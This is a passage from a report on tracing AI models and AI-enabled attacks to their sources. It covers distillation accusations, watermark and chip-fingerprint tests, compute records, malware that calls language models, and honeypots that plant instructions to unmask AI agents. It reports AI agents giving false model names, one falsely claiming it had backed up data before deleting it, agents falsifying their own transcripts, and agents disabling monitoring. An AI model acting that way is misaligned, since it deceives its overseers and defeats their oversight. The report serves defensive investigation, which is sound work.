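The accusers have interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with cheap Chinese models, and Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that Chinese labs' progress was not a sign that the restrictions had failed, because much of that progress depended on capabilities taken from American models. The US agencies used the advisory to dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own training data.

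None of this makes the account records false, and a company would take a serious risk by inventing millions of exchanges when a court might one day examine its logs. These interests are a better reason to doubt the second claim, because it explains away a competitor's success and there is little public evidence for it.

### Looking for the teacher in the student

A model trained on watermarked text from another model can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al.) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on a watermarked model's answers slightly favoured the watermark's "green" tokens in its own predictions. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights, the researchers could detect this preference with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Detection would be harder for a large commercial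 model, because its developer mixes many sources of training data and may train it much further afterwards.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This could be important evidence, but to judge it, outsiders need to know which watermark was found and how often the test gives a false match. It was probably not Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic introduced only in August. Gemini's is more plausible because it is older.

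Researchers have also designed fingerprints specifically to detect distillation. In *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (2023), Zhao, Wang and Li made the probabilities of two groups of words rise and fall in a secret wave pattern, then looked for the same wave in suspect models. Their method identified distilled copies better than earlier methods did after attempts to remove the watermark. They tested it on translation and story-writing models, which are much smaller and narrower than the models in these disputes.

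Without a planted signal, investigators can compare the models' writing styles. Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify which model on a list of candidates (the "teacher") had produced the outputs used to train another (the "student"). Shared phrases were unreliable evidence, but students did inherit their teacher's sentence patterns, such as the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives. In an investigation, the real teacher might not be on the list.

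The best detectors that Desai and colleagues tested usually misidentified the accused companies' models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as Claude, which fits the accusations. However, if a researcher collects samples through a service that secretly relays requests to the teacher model, some answers attributed to the student may come from the teacher. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight, so investigators should download the weights and generate the samples themselves.

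The Jamestown Foundation also describes a Chinese study in which researchers got models to drop their trained identity. Qwen-Max called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. The Foundation cites these answers as support for Bessent's claim, but a model misidentifying itself is much weaker evidence than a watermark.

### Innocent explanations

The public web is full of AI-generated text, so a developer that trains on web pages will inevitably collect some. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained its base model on synthetic data, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers by OpenAI's models. Training on such pages could easily explain why a model calls itself ChatGPT, and might explain a general resemblance in style.

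Web data containing the teacher's answers is a less plausible explanation for shared features that seldom reach the web, such as the teacher's hidden reasoning. It is also less plausible when the student appears only weeks after the teacher, because people have had little time to publish the teacher's answers. An investigator who suspects that Kimi K3 learned from Fable 5 should therefore look for habits that Fable 5 has and older Claude models lack.

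Data from third parties is harder to rule out. A developer may buy examples from a contractor without knowing that the contractor used Claude to write them, or download a public collection of AI conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded from their users. Such a buyer could train a model that behaves much like Claude without having any Claude accounts. Whether the buyer did anything wrong would depend on what it knew about the source of the data.

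AI companies also hold such accounts for ordinary reasons, such as testing rival models and using them to write code. Many of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could have been testing, but testing is a much less convincing explanation for 151 million exchanges, or for thousands of nearly identical requests for written-out reasoning.

### Connecting the logs to the student

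An accuser with good logs could test whether a particular student model was trained on the collected answers. For example, Anthropic could take 10,000 answers that it believes Moonshot collected and have the same Claude model answer the same prompts again with the same settings. It would then check which answer in each pair Kimi K3 assigns a higher probability. Both answers come from the same Claude model, so a student that never trained on the collected answers should assign them the higher probability in about half the pairs. A rate of 52% would be four standard deviations above chance, which would happen by luck about once in 30,000 tests.

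A similar style or old AI text on the web would not produce that difference, but resold copies of the same transcripts could, so investigators would still need the account records to show who collected them. A negative result would not clear the developer, which might have rewritten the answers before training or used Claude only for grading. An independent laboratory should choose the pairs, since an accuser could otherwise try many samples and publish the one that best supports the accusation.

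In the advisory, the agencies also suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. These changes could also provide evidence. If a provider gave a distinctive harmless error to only one group of accounts and the error later turned up in a student model, it would connect that group to the student's training. But The Next Web warns that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. A provider that wanted evidence could avoid most of this harm by varying its wording instead of its facts.

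## Chip, cloud and energy records as evidence of who trained a model

A developer's own training records would settle many disputes about where a model came from, but an accused company may refuse to hand them over. Training a large model also leaves records with other organisations, because it occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks.

### What a training run leaves behind

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show |
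|---|---|---|
| Chip orders, serial numbers and shipping papers | Chip makers, resellers, freight companies, customs | Who bought the chips and their stated destination |
| Cloud contracts and bills | The cloud company and its customer | Who rented how many chips, and when |
| Power records and building permits | Electricity suppliers and local governments | The size of a site and when it opened |
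| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | Construction dates and cooling equipment |
| Statements by staff and suppliers | The people concerned, and anyone they told | Which project used the chips |

Only staff and suppliers are likely to name the model that a cluster (a group of linked chips) trained, and they may be mistaken or exaggerate to impress investors. The other records can show that a company had the means to train a model, but many companies have those means.

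### Checking DeepSeek's figures

When a developer publishes figures about a training run, investigators can check whether they fit together. The usual estimate of the compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

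In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek declared that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek also declared 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. Each chip must therefore have averaged about 330 trillion operations per second. That is a third of its rated speed for 16-bit calculations (about 990 trillion), which is plausible for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit calculations, for which the rated speed is twice as high, so the chips probably ran at less than a third of their rated speed overall.

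*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions doubts about DeepSeek's figures and says Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported. But Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The same calculation gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each of Meta's chips, so DeepSeek's low total is not suspicious in itself.

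This calculation shows only that DeepSeek's declared figures are consistent with each other. They could still be false, because doubling both the tokens and the chip-hours would give the same speed per chip. Outsiders can check the number of parameters, because DeepSeek published the weights, but they can't check the tokens or the chip-hours. The calculation can expose only an impossible claim, such as 300,000 chip-hours, which would have required each chip to work faster than its rated 8-bit speed.

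The calculation also can't settle the argument over DeepSeek's declared cost of $5.576 million, which US agencies disputed in their September advisory. For that figure, DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it could have spent far more on developing the model without the figure being false.

### Following the chips

The United States bars exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Some of the best public evidence about who has these chips comes from criminal cases. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October to charges including conspiracy to violate export controls. Prosecutors had charged Sun and two others in March with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion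 of American AI technology to China. One of the others, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed. But because the crime was the export, prosecutors in such a case don't have to show who used the servers, let alone which model was trained on them.

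The cases also show why investigators can't rely on shipping papers alone. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes relabelled goods, transit points in Southeast Asia and companies that appeared legitimate. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced other chips through university purchases and examined who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. Ownership records can help because the company named on an invoice may be a front. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

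A hidden tracker could show where a server goes more reliably than paperwork can. The heise online article *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* reports that US authorities have secretly fitted trackers to some servers that sellers are barred from sending to China. It cites a Reuters report based on anonymous sources.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates with 90% confidence that chips worth between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

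DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for about 140 clusters of that size, so an investigator can't rule out a Chinese developer by showing that it legally bought too few chips.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu: "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Wu's example is a chip in Malaysia that a customer in Shenzhen uses remotely.

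When a model is trained on rented chips, sales records identify the owner of the data centre, and investigators need the cloud contract to identify the customer. That customer may be a subsidiary or a reseller, and there may be several such layers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reports that officials feared Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), an investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

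### Which chips DeepSeek used

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that people had dismantled abroad and brought into China. According to China Money Network, DeepSeek did not respond at the time, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it called "far-fetched". The public had no technical evidence either way until November 2026, when Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, looked for traces of the chips in published weights.

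Like the independence test, the method relies on traces of a model's random starting weights. These traces remain because training hardly changes some weights, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training data. A chip splits the generation of the random numbers among thousands of parallel threads, and the number of threads affects where each random number ends up. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, use 270,336 threads, while Blackwell chips use 303,104 or 311,296.

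Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports matches with Blackwell for six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and thread layouts. In a search that large, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

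Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the layout, but a specially configured AMD chip can produce the same one. The researchers compared 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The researchers could not rule out AMD chips for the other five models, but they consider this very unlikely because the developer would have had to configure its chips unusually. The AMD chips also need a licence for export to China.

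The match shows which kind of chip generated the starting numbers. A developer could generate them on one machine and train on others, though it would have little reason to. The method also can't show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have rented them legally outside China. The match is therefore evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, but only weak evidence that anyone smuggled them.

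DeepSeek-V3's weights match Hopper chips, which is consistent with the company's declaration that it used the H800. But the method can't distinguish the H800 from the H100, which the United States had already barred from China. The test may also become less useful, because developers now know about it and could probably avoid leaving this trace.

### Data centres seen from space

A large data centre is hard to hide because its chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation surveys such sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. Staff count the cooling units outside a building, estimate the capacity of each from its size and fans, and calculate:

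computing power (in watts) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

They then divide by the power needed for each chip and its supporting equipment to estimate the number of chips. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, at one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI warns that the real cooling capacity could be as much as twice the estimate or as little as half of it. When it had another figure for comparison, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison slightly overstates the cooling model's accuracy because Epoch AI had used the same figures to adjust the model. A further analysis suggests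 that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI staff once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious outside fans. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

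On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The database is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts. DeepSeek-V3's declared cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed only about 3 megawatts. Unemployment Labs estimates that training Kimi K3 took between 1,000 and 8,000 Blackwell chips, which would need roughly 2 to 17 megawatts. Either cluster could fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre, and a satellite survey would probably not find it.

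A company's control of a very large site is weak evidence of which models it trained there, because the site could train many different models in a short time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the capacity of 199,000 H100s. If developers could spread the work evenly across all of them, they could repeat the whole DeepSeek-V3 training run in about 14 hours. It can also be unclear who uses a site, and Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative".

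### Connecting a cluster to particular weights

Suppose investigators prove that a company rented 2,048 chips in Malaysia from March to May and released a model in June. The dates are consistent with the company training the model on those chips, but it could have used them to serve customers or train a different model. Comparing the model's weights with those of other models might show which model it was derived from, but not where it was trained.

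Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for a developer to prove what data produced a set of weights. The developer gives an inspector the data, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The inspector then makes several checks:

- **The starting point.** The developer must calculate the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing even one character would produce a different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that leads to the same weights.
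- **Recent memory.** Like the test of training order, this check relies on models remembering recent text slightly better. Each checkpoint should show this for the data that the developer says came immediately before it.
- **Retraining.** The inspector repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that the results are close to the next checkpoint. They won't be identical, because of small differences in the hardware.

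Choi and colleagues tested this method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The checks exposed several kinds of false record, including invented checkpoints and two training runs presented as one. Retraining could also detect undeclared data that made up 5% of a stretch of training. But the GPT-2 run used about 1/500,000 of the compute of DeepSeek-V3, so its success is limited evidence that the method would work for a leading model.

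The new checks would add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run, not counting any retraining. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 36,000 chip-hours, or $72,000 at the price DeepSeek assumed. Retraining takes more compute, so an inspector has to choose which stretches to repeat. If a developer had hidden data in 20 of 100 stretches, repeating ten at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 10% if only one stretch had hidden data. A sudden change in the weights may show the inspector where to look, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions in a few places could go undetected.

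The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks, because the data from those attempts doesn't exist before training begins. This gap is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The inspector also needs suitable chips and access to the developer's most valuable secrets.

The bigger limitation for attribution is that the proof links a model's weights to its training data but doesn't identify the company that trained it. Someone who stole a complete set of training records could also pass the checks, so investigators would still need dated bills or records from the chips to show who did the training. The developer must also prepare for the checks before training starts, and one that wants to stay hidden will not do so.

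### Logs kept by chips

In an earlier paper, Shavit proposed a way to fill part of this gap. Chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would later compare the hashes with the developer's declared training run. A match would connect a particular chip to a particular model. Investigators could then use serial numbers and sales records to find the chip's owner, and cloud records to find the customer.

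Inspectors could look for a secret training run by examining a random sample of chips. If the run had used 2,048 of a country's million chips, a sample of about 1,500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that inspectors know where all million chips are, that the owners let them in, and that nobody has altered the logs. Smuggled chips would probably not be on the inspectors' list.

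### Checking a chip's location

Governments have shown more interest in a simpler check, which only establishes where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a system of trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

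distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. The chip could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, since a busy network can also cause a delay.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, concludes that this kind of check, with physical inspections to follow up leads, is the most practical option. It warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET recommends that an independent organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This seems sensible because a chip maker could lose sales by reporting its own customers.

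Developers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026), but whether the checks would work for every exported chip is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. In mid-November 2026, the Senate was still considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation. The draft would allow inspections or company statements instead of signals from the chip.

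Even a perfect location check would not identify the user. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of the work as separate tasks. The chip used by Wu's customer in Shenzhen would pass the location check because it is in Malaysia.

### Small training runs

Compute records are least useful when someone has only retrained an existing model. DeepSeek declared 5,000 chip-hours for the final stage of V3's training, after the model had learned from its main dataset. One eight-chip server could do that much work in 26 days for about $10,000.

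A criminal group that adapted an open-weight model for fraud might need even less computing power. It would not have to smuggle thousands of chips or build anything a satellite could see. If it rented a server, the cloud company would have a billing record, but investigators would need another clue to distinguish that record from those of other customers who rented similar servers.

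## Investigating from outside without the developer's help

Investigators who get no help from a developer or provider can still examine what an attack left on the victim's computers and what the attackers exposed by mistake. They can also set up decoys, read public posts and interview people.

| Material | Link it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and the prompts inside it | Action to model, if the code names one | The program may be a test or a research project |
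| API keys in the code | Action to provider, and to an account if the provider helps | The key may be stolen |
| Network traffic | Action to an AI service | Ordinary software contacts the same services |
| Decoy systems | Action to an AI agent, sometimes to a model | Agents may lie or avoid the decoy |
| Files from an attacker's server | Action to model and operator | Someone may have planted them as a false flag |
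| Public posts and websites | Output to operator | Identities may be fake |
| Interviews and leaked documents | Operator to organisation or state | Sources may be mistaken or have an agenda |

### Malware that names its model

In July 2025, Ukrainian government offices received emails from a sender posing as a ministry representative. The attachment hid a program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named LAMEHUG. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the program contained written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting details about the computer and copying documents. It sent these descriptions to a language model, which returned commands for the computer to run.

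The model LAMEHUG used was easy to identify because the program had to request it by name. LAMEHUG used Hugging Face's API to reach Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Anyone with a copy of the program can check this, and Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* also describes LAMEHUG's use of models on Hugging Face.

The model's name did not help identify the attackers, since anyone can use Qwen. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, describes APT28 as a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. The emails came from a hijacked account and the attackers ran the operation through hacked servers, so neither led directly to them. CERT-UA did not explain why it suspected APT28, as Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug"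 malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) noted.

Google's threat researchers named the same group that November, though perhaps not independently. The summary in MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, attributes the malware to APT28 without giving a level of confidence. Readers of that summary alone would not know that CERT-UA had been less certain.

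### Searching for keys and prompts

Malware that calls a hosted model needs a prompt and usually an API key, and its author often leaves both in the code. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for them on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe a year-long search for the patterns that providers build into their keys, which found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless programs whose authors had exposed a key by accident, according to Paganini's *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (2025). The team also searched for prompts and had a language model judge which were malicious.

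These searches uncovered MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal used an OpenAI web address the company retired in November 2023. Its author probably wrote it before then, because a program written later would not have worked. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

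A key also points to an account, but only the provider can say whose account it is, and the attacker may have stolen the key. Truffle Security found 11,496 working keys for AI providers in AI training datasets. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes other ways to use models without paying, which leave no payment trail.

Network traffic can show that an infected computer contacted an AI service, but Akamai found malware that disguised its ordinary communications as requests to one. Traffic is even less useful when attackers run an AI agent on their own computers, because the victim's network then carries the agent's commands but not its requests to the model. In *LLMs & Ransomware*, SentinelLABS expects the most capable criminal groups to run open-weight models themselves, in which case there may be no provider to ask.

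### PromptLock

In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write attack scripts. ESET found it on VirusTotal, where both researchers and victims upload files.

PromptLock was a university prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues built it to show that language models could carry out complete attacks. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they uploaded it during testing without clearly marking it as academic work.

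The researchers contacted ESET, which updated its announcement on September 3. ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, though iTnews reports that the company had attributed it to malicious actors. ESET could tell from the code that the program used AI and how it worked, but it needed the researchers to explain why they had written it.

A file from a public collection is weak evidence that an attack took place. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, examined 405 malware samples with some link to AI. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's software, and seven of those were versions of the same ransomware. The largest group among the rest was demonstration code, some of it with ransom addresses from which nobody could collect money.

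The 3% figure is not a good guide to AI-enabled attacks in 2026. The sample included ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename, and the records from customers' computers ended in June 2025, before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG.

### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

When an agent runs on the attacker's computer, investigators may still recognise it by its behaviour. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder that encrypted 1,342 items in a company's configuration system and demanded payment in Bitcoin. After one failed login, the intruder worked out a likely cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It sent more than 600 different pieces of code, many with comments explaining its choice of targets. It also acted on planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

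This is strong evidence that a language model was writing the attack code, but weaker evidence that nobody was directing it, because Clark could not see the operator's instructions. Clark also did not identify the model.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. The address is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark could not tell which, and an investigator who relied on the wallet to identify the operator might accuse a stranger.

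### Decoys

A honeypot is a fake computer system that defenders set up to attract attackers. Reworr and Volkov, of the AI safety group Palisade Research, adapted honeypots to detect AI agents by planting instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary hacking program would ignore. They also check whether the timing of the replies fits a language model. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) reported six possible agents among 813,202 interactions. By December 2025, the project's dashboard showed 14 possible agents, three of them confirmed, among 16.6 million interactions.

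That is less than one possible agent per million interactions, but it is a minimum, because the decoys miss agents that ignore the instructions or stay away.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that are also designed to identify the attacking model. One poses as a server holding passwords and keys for electricity substations. To get them, the agent must state which model it runs on and write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. If the agent gives no credible name, a classifier compares its writing with samples from known models. Together, these two methods identified the right one of 15 models in 90% to 92% of attacks on two decoys, including attacks with tasks or agent software that were new to the classifier. The writing alone identified the right model about half the time or less.

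Investigators should be wary of the names that agents give. About a third of the attacks included at least one false name, and 13 of the 15 models called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point in the tests on the substation decoy. In one attack, Kimi K3 claimed to be Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anyone who believed the first name in every log would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Pasquini and colleagues did better by ignoring the names of retired models and other common false names.

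When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. The writing alone still identified the right model 77% of the time. Investigators would be safer accepting a model's stated name only if the writing also matches it.

The classifier needs samples of a model's writing, but an agent can name the model it runs on even if investigators have never seen that model. A decoy might therefore have helped Hugging Face identify the unreleased OpenAI model in its systems. In a small trial on the internet, researchers used a decoy to identify an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1, a model they had not tested. That identification presumably depended on what the agent said about itself, so it needs confirmation.

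Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. It uses differences between harnesses, such as how they hide passwords from the model and how long they let a slow command run. The decoy picked the right harness out of four in 92% of attacks. This could help investigators link attacks, but many unrelated people use the same harness.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend public funding for decoys of this kind and want organisations that already run honeypots to start recording agents' activity. They also warn that attackers are dividing work among several models, so a decoy may identify only one of those models.

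### Files that attackers leave exposed

Some of the most complete outside investigations have depended on attackers' mistakes. In a 2026 case, an AI agent started a file server in its operator's home directory and exposed everything there to the internet. Unit 42 found session logs, API keys, target lists and the settings of several AI tools. The logs showed that the agent ran mainly on DeepSeek, using a harness called Hermes Agent.

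Unit 42 also identified two of the operator's aliases and used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to place the operator in Zhuhai, China. It described the operator as an opportunistic hacker and did not attribute the campaign to the Chinese state. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The operator had used OpenAI's coding tool through a proxy, so outsiders would have struggled to find the account.

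In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko (2026) report finding 585 exposed files from an attack on the ministry. Agent logs showed Hermes searching the ministry's systems, and a settings file recorded the internet address from which someone had connected to the server. But Hermes can run many models, so its presence does not identify the model. A Chinese word in a password suggests the operator knew Chinese, but that is very weak evidence that the operator worked for China.

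### Tracing a network of fake news sites

People who run influence campaigns also make mistakes in public. In May 2024, Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, described a network of fake news sites that it called CopyCop. The operators took articles from real news outlets and used a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. Some of the articles still included the instructions to the model, which left little doubt that the operators had used AI.

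Researchers and journalists linked the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, partly through shared web hosting. The evidence tying him to Russian military intelligence came instead from a European intelligence service's documents, which The Washington Post reported on in October 2024. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government.

In 2025, Insikt Group reported that the network was running its own versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. If so, investigators would have to look for records at the company hosting the server.

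### The Berkeley Protocol

Exposed files and fake news sites can disappear within hours, so investigators need to preserve them in a form that others can check. The main guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office published in 2020. They wrote it mainly for investigations of war crimes and human rights violations, but much of it applies equally well to AI incidents.

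For a web page, the protocol recommends saving the address, a full image of the page, its source code, and any embedded files and metadata. Investigators should also record who collected the material and when, and calculate a hash of each file. They should keep an untouched original and work on a copy. They can use the hash to detect later changes, but not to tell whether the file was genuine when it was collected.

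To verify material under the protocol, investigators examine its source (who posted it and whether they could have known about what it describes), the technical details of the file, and whether the content agrees with other evidence. For example, they might compare the times and commands in an agent's log from an exposed server with the victim's records. If they match, the log is much harder to dismiss as planted.

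AI makes each of these checks harder, because a model can write a plausible log, a matching news article and posts from several supposed witnesses. Ten websites that repeat an AI-generated claim count as one source. Even a genuine log can contain false statements by the agent. In the JADEPUFFER case, the agent wrote that it had backed up the victim's data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. Investigators should check such a claim against the network records to see whether any data was sent out.

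### What outsiders have managed to prove

Outside investigators have reliably shown that attackers used AI. They have also identified the model or service when its name was in the code or in files from the attacker's server. Decoys may make identification depend less on luck, but so far their accuracy is known mainly from laboratory tests. Identifying a hosted model from an ordinary attack log remains difficult, and usually only its provider can confirm which account was used. Outsiders have seldom shown on their own who gave the orders. CERT-UA published no reasons for suspecting APT28, and the evidence connecting CopyCop to Russian military intelligence came from an intelligence service.

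## Obtaining and authenticating records that the accused holds

Sometimes the company that holds the records investigators need is also the suspect. What investigators can get from it depends mostly on whether it wants to help and which government it answers to.

### A developer that cooperates

A willing developer can hand over almost all the evidence it holds, including account records, transcripts, monitoring alerts, training records and the weights. It can also delete or fabricate almost any of it, because outsiders don't know which files exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for providers to disclose evidence, so each inquiry has to negotiate its own access, as METR did with OpenAI. An investigator from another country normally can't compel the company to provide more than it offers.

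Even an honest developer may hand over false records, because AI agents can tamper with them. Some agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

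### Reporting and retention laws

| Law | Applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2, 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026 | Document serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Log events automatically, keep the logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |
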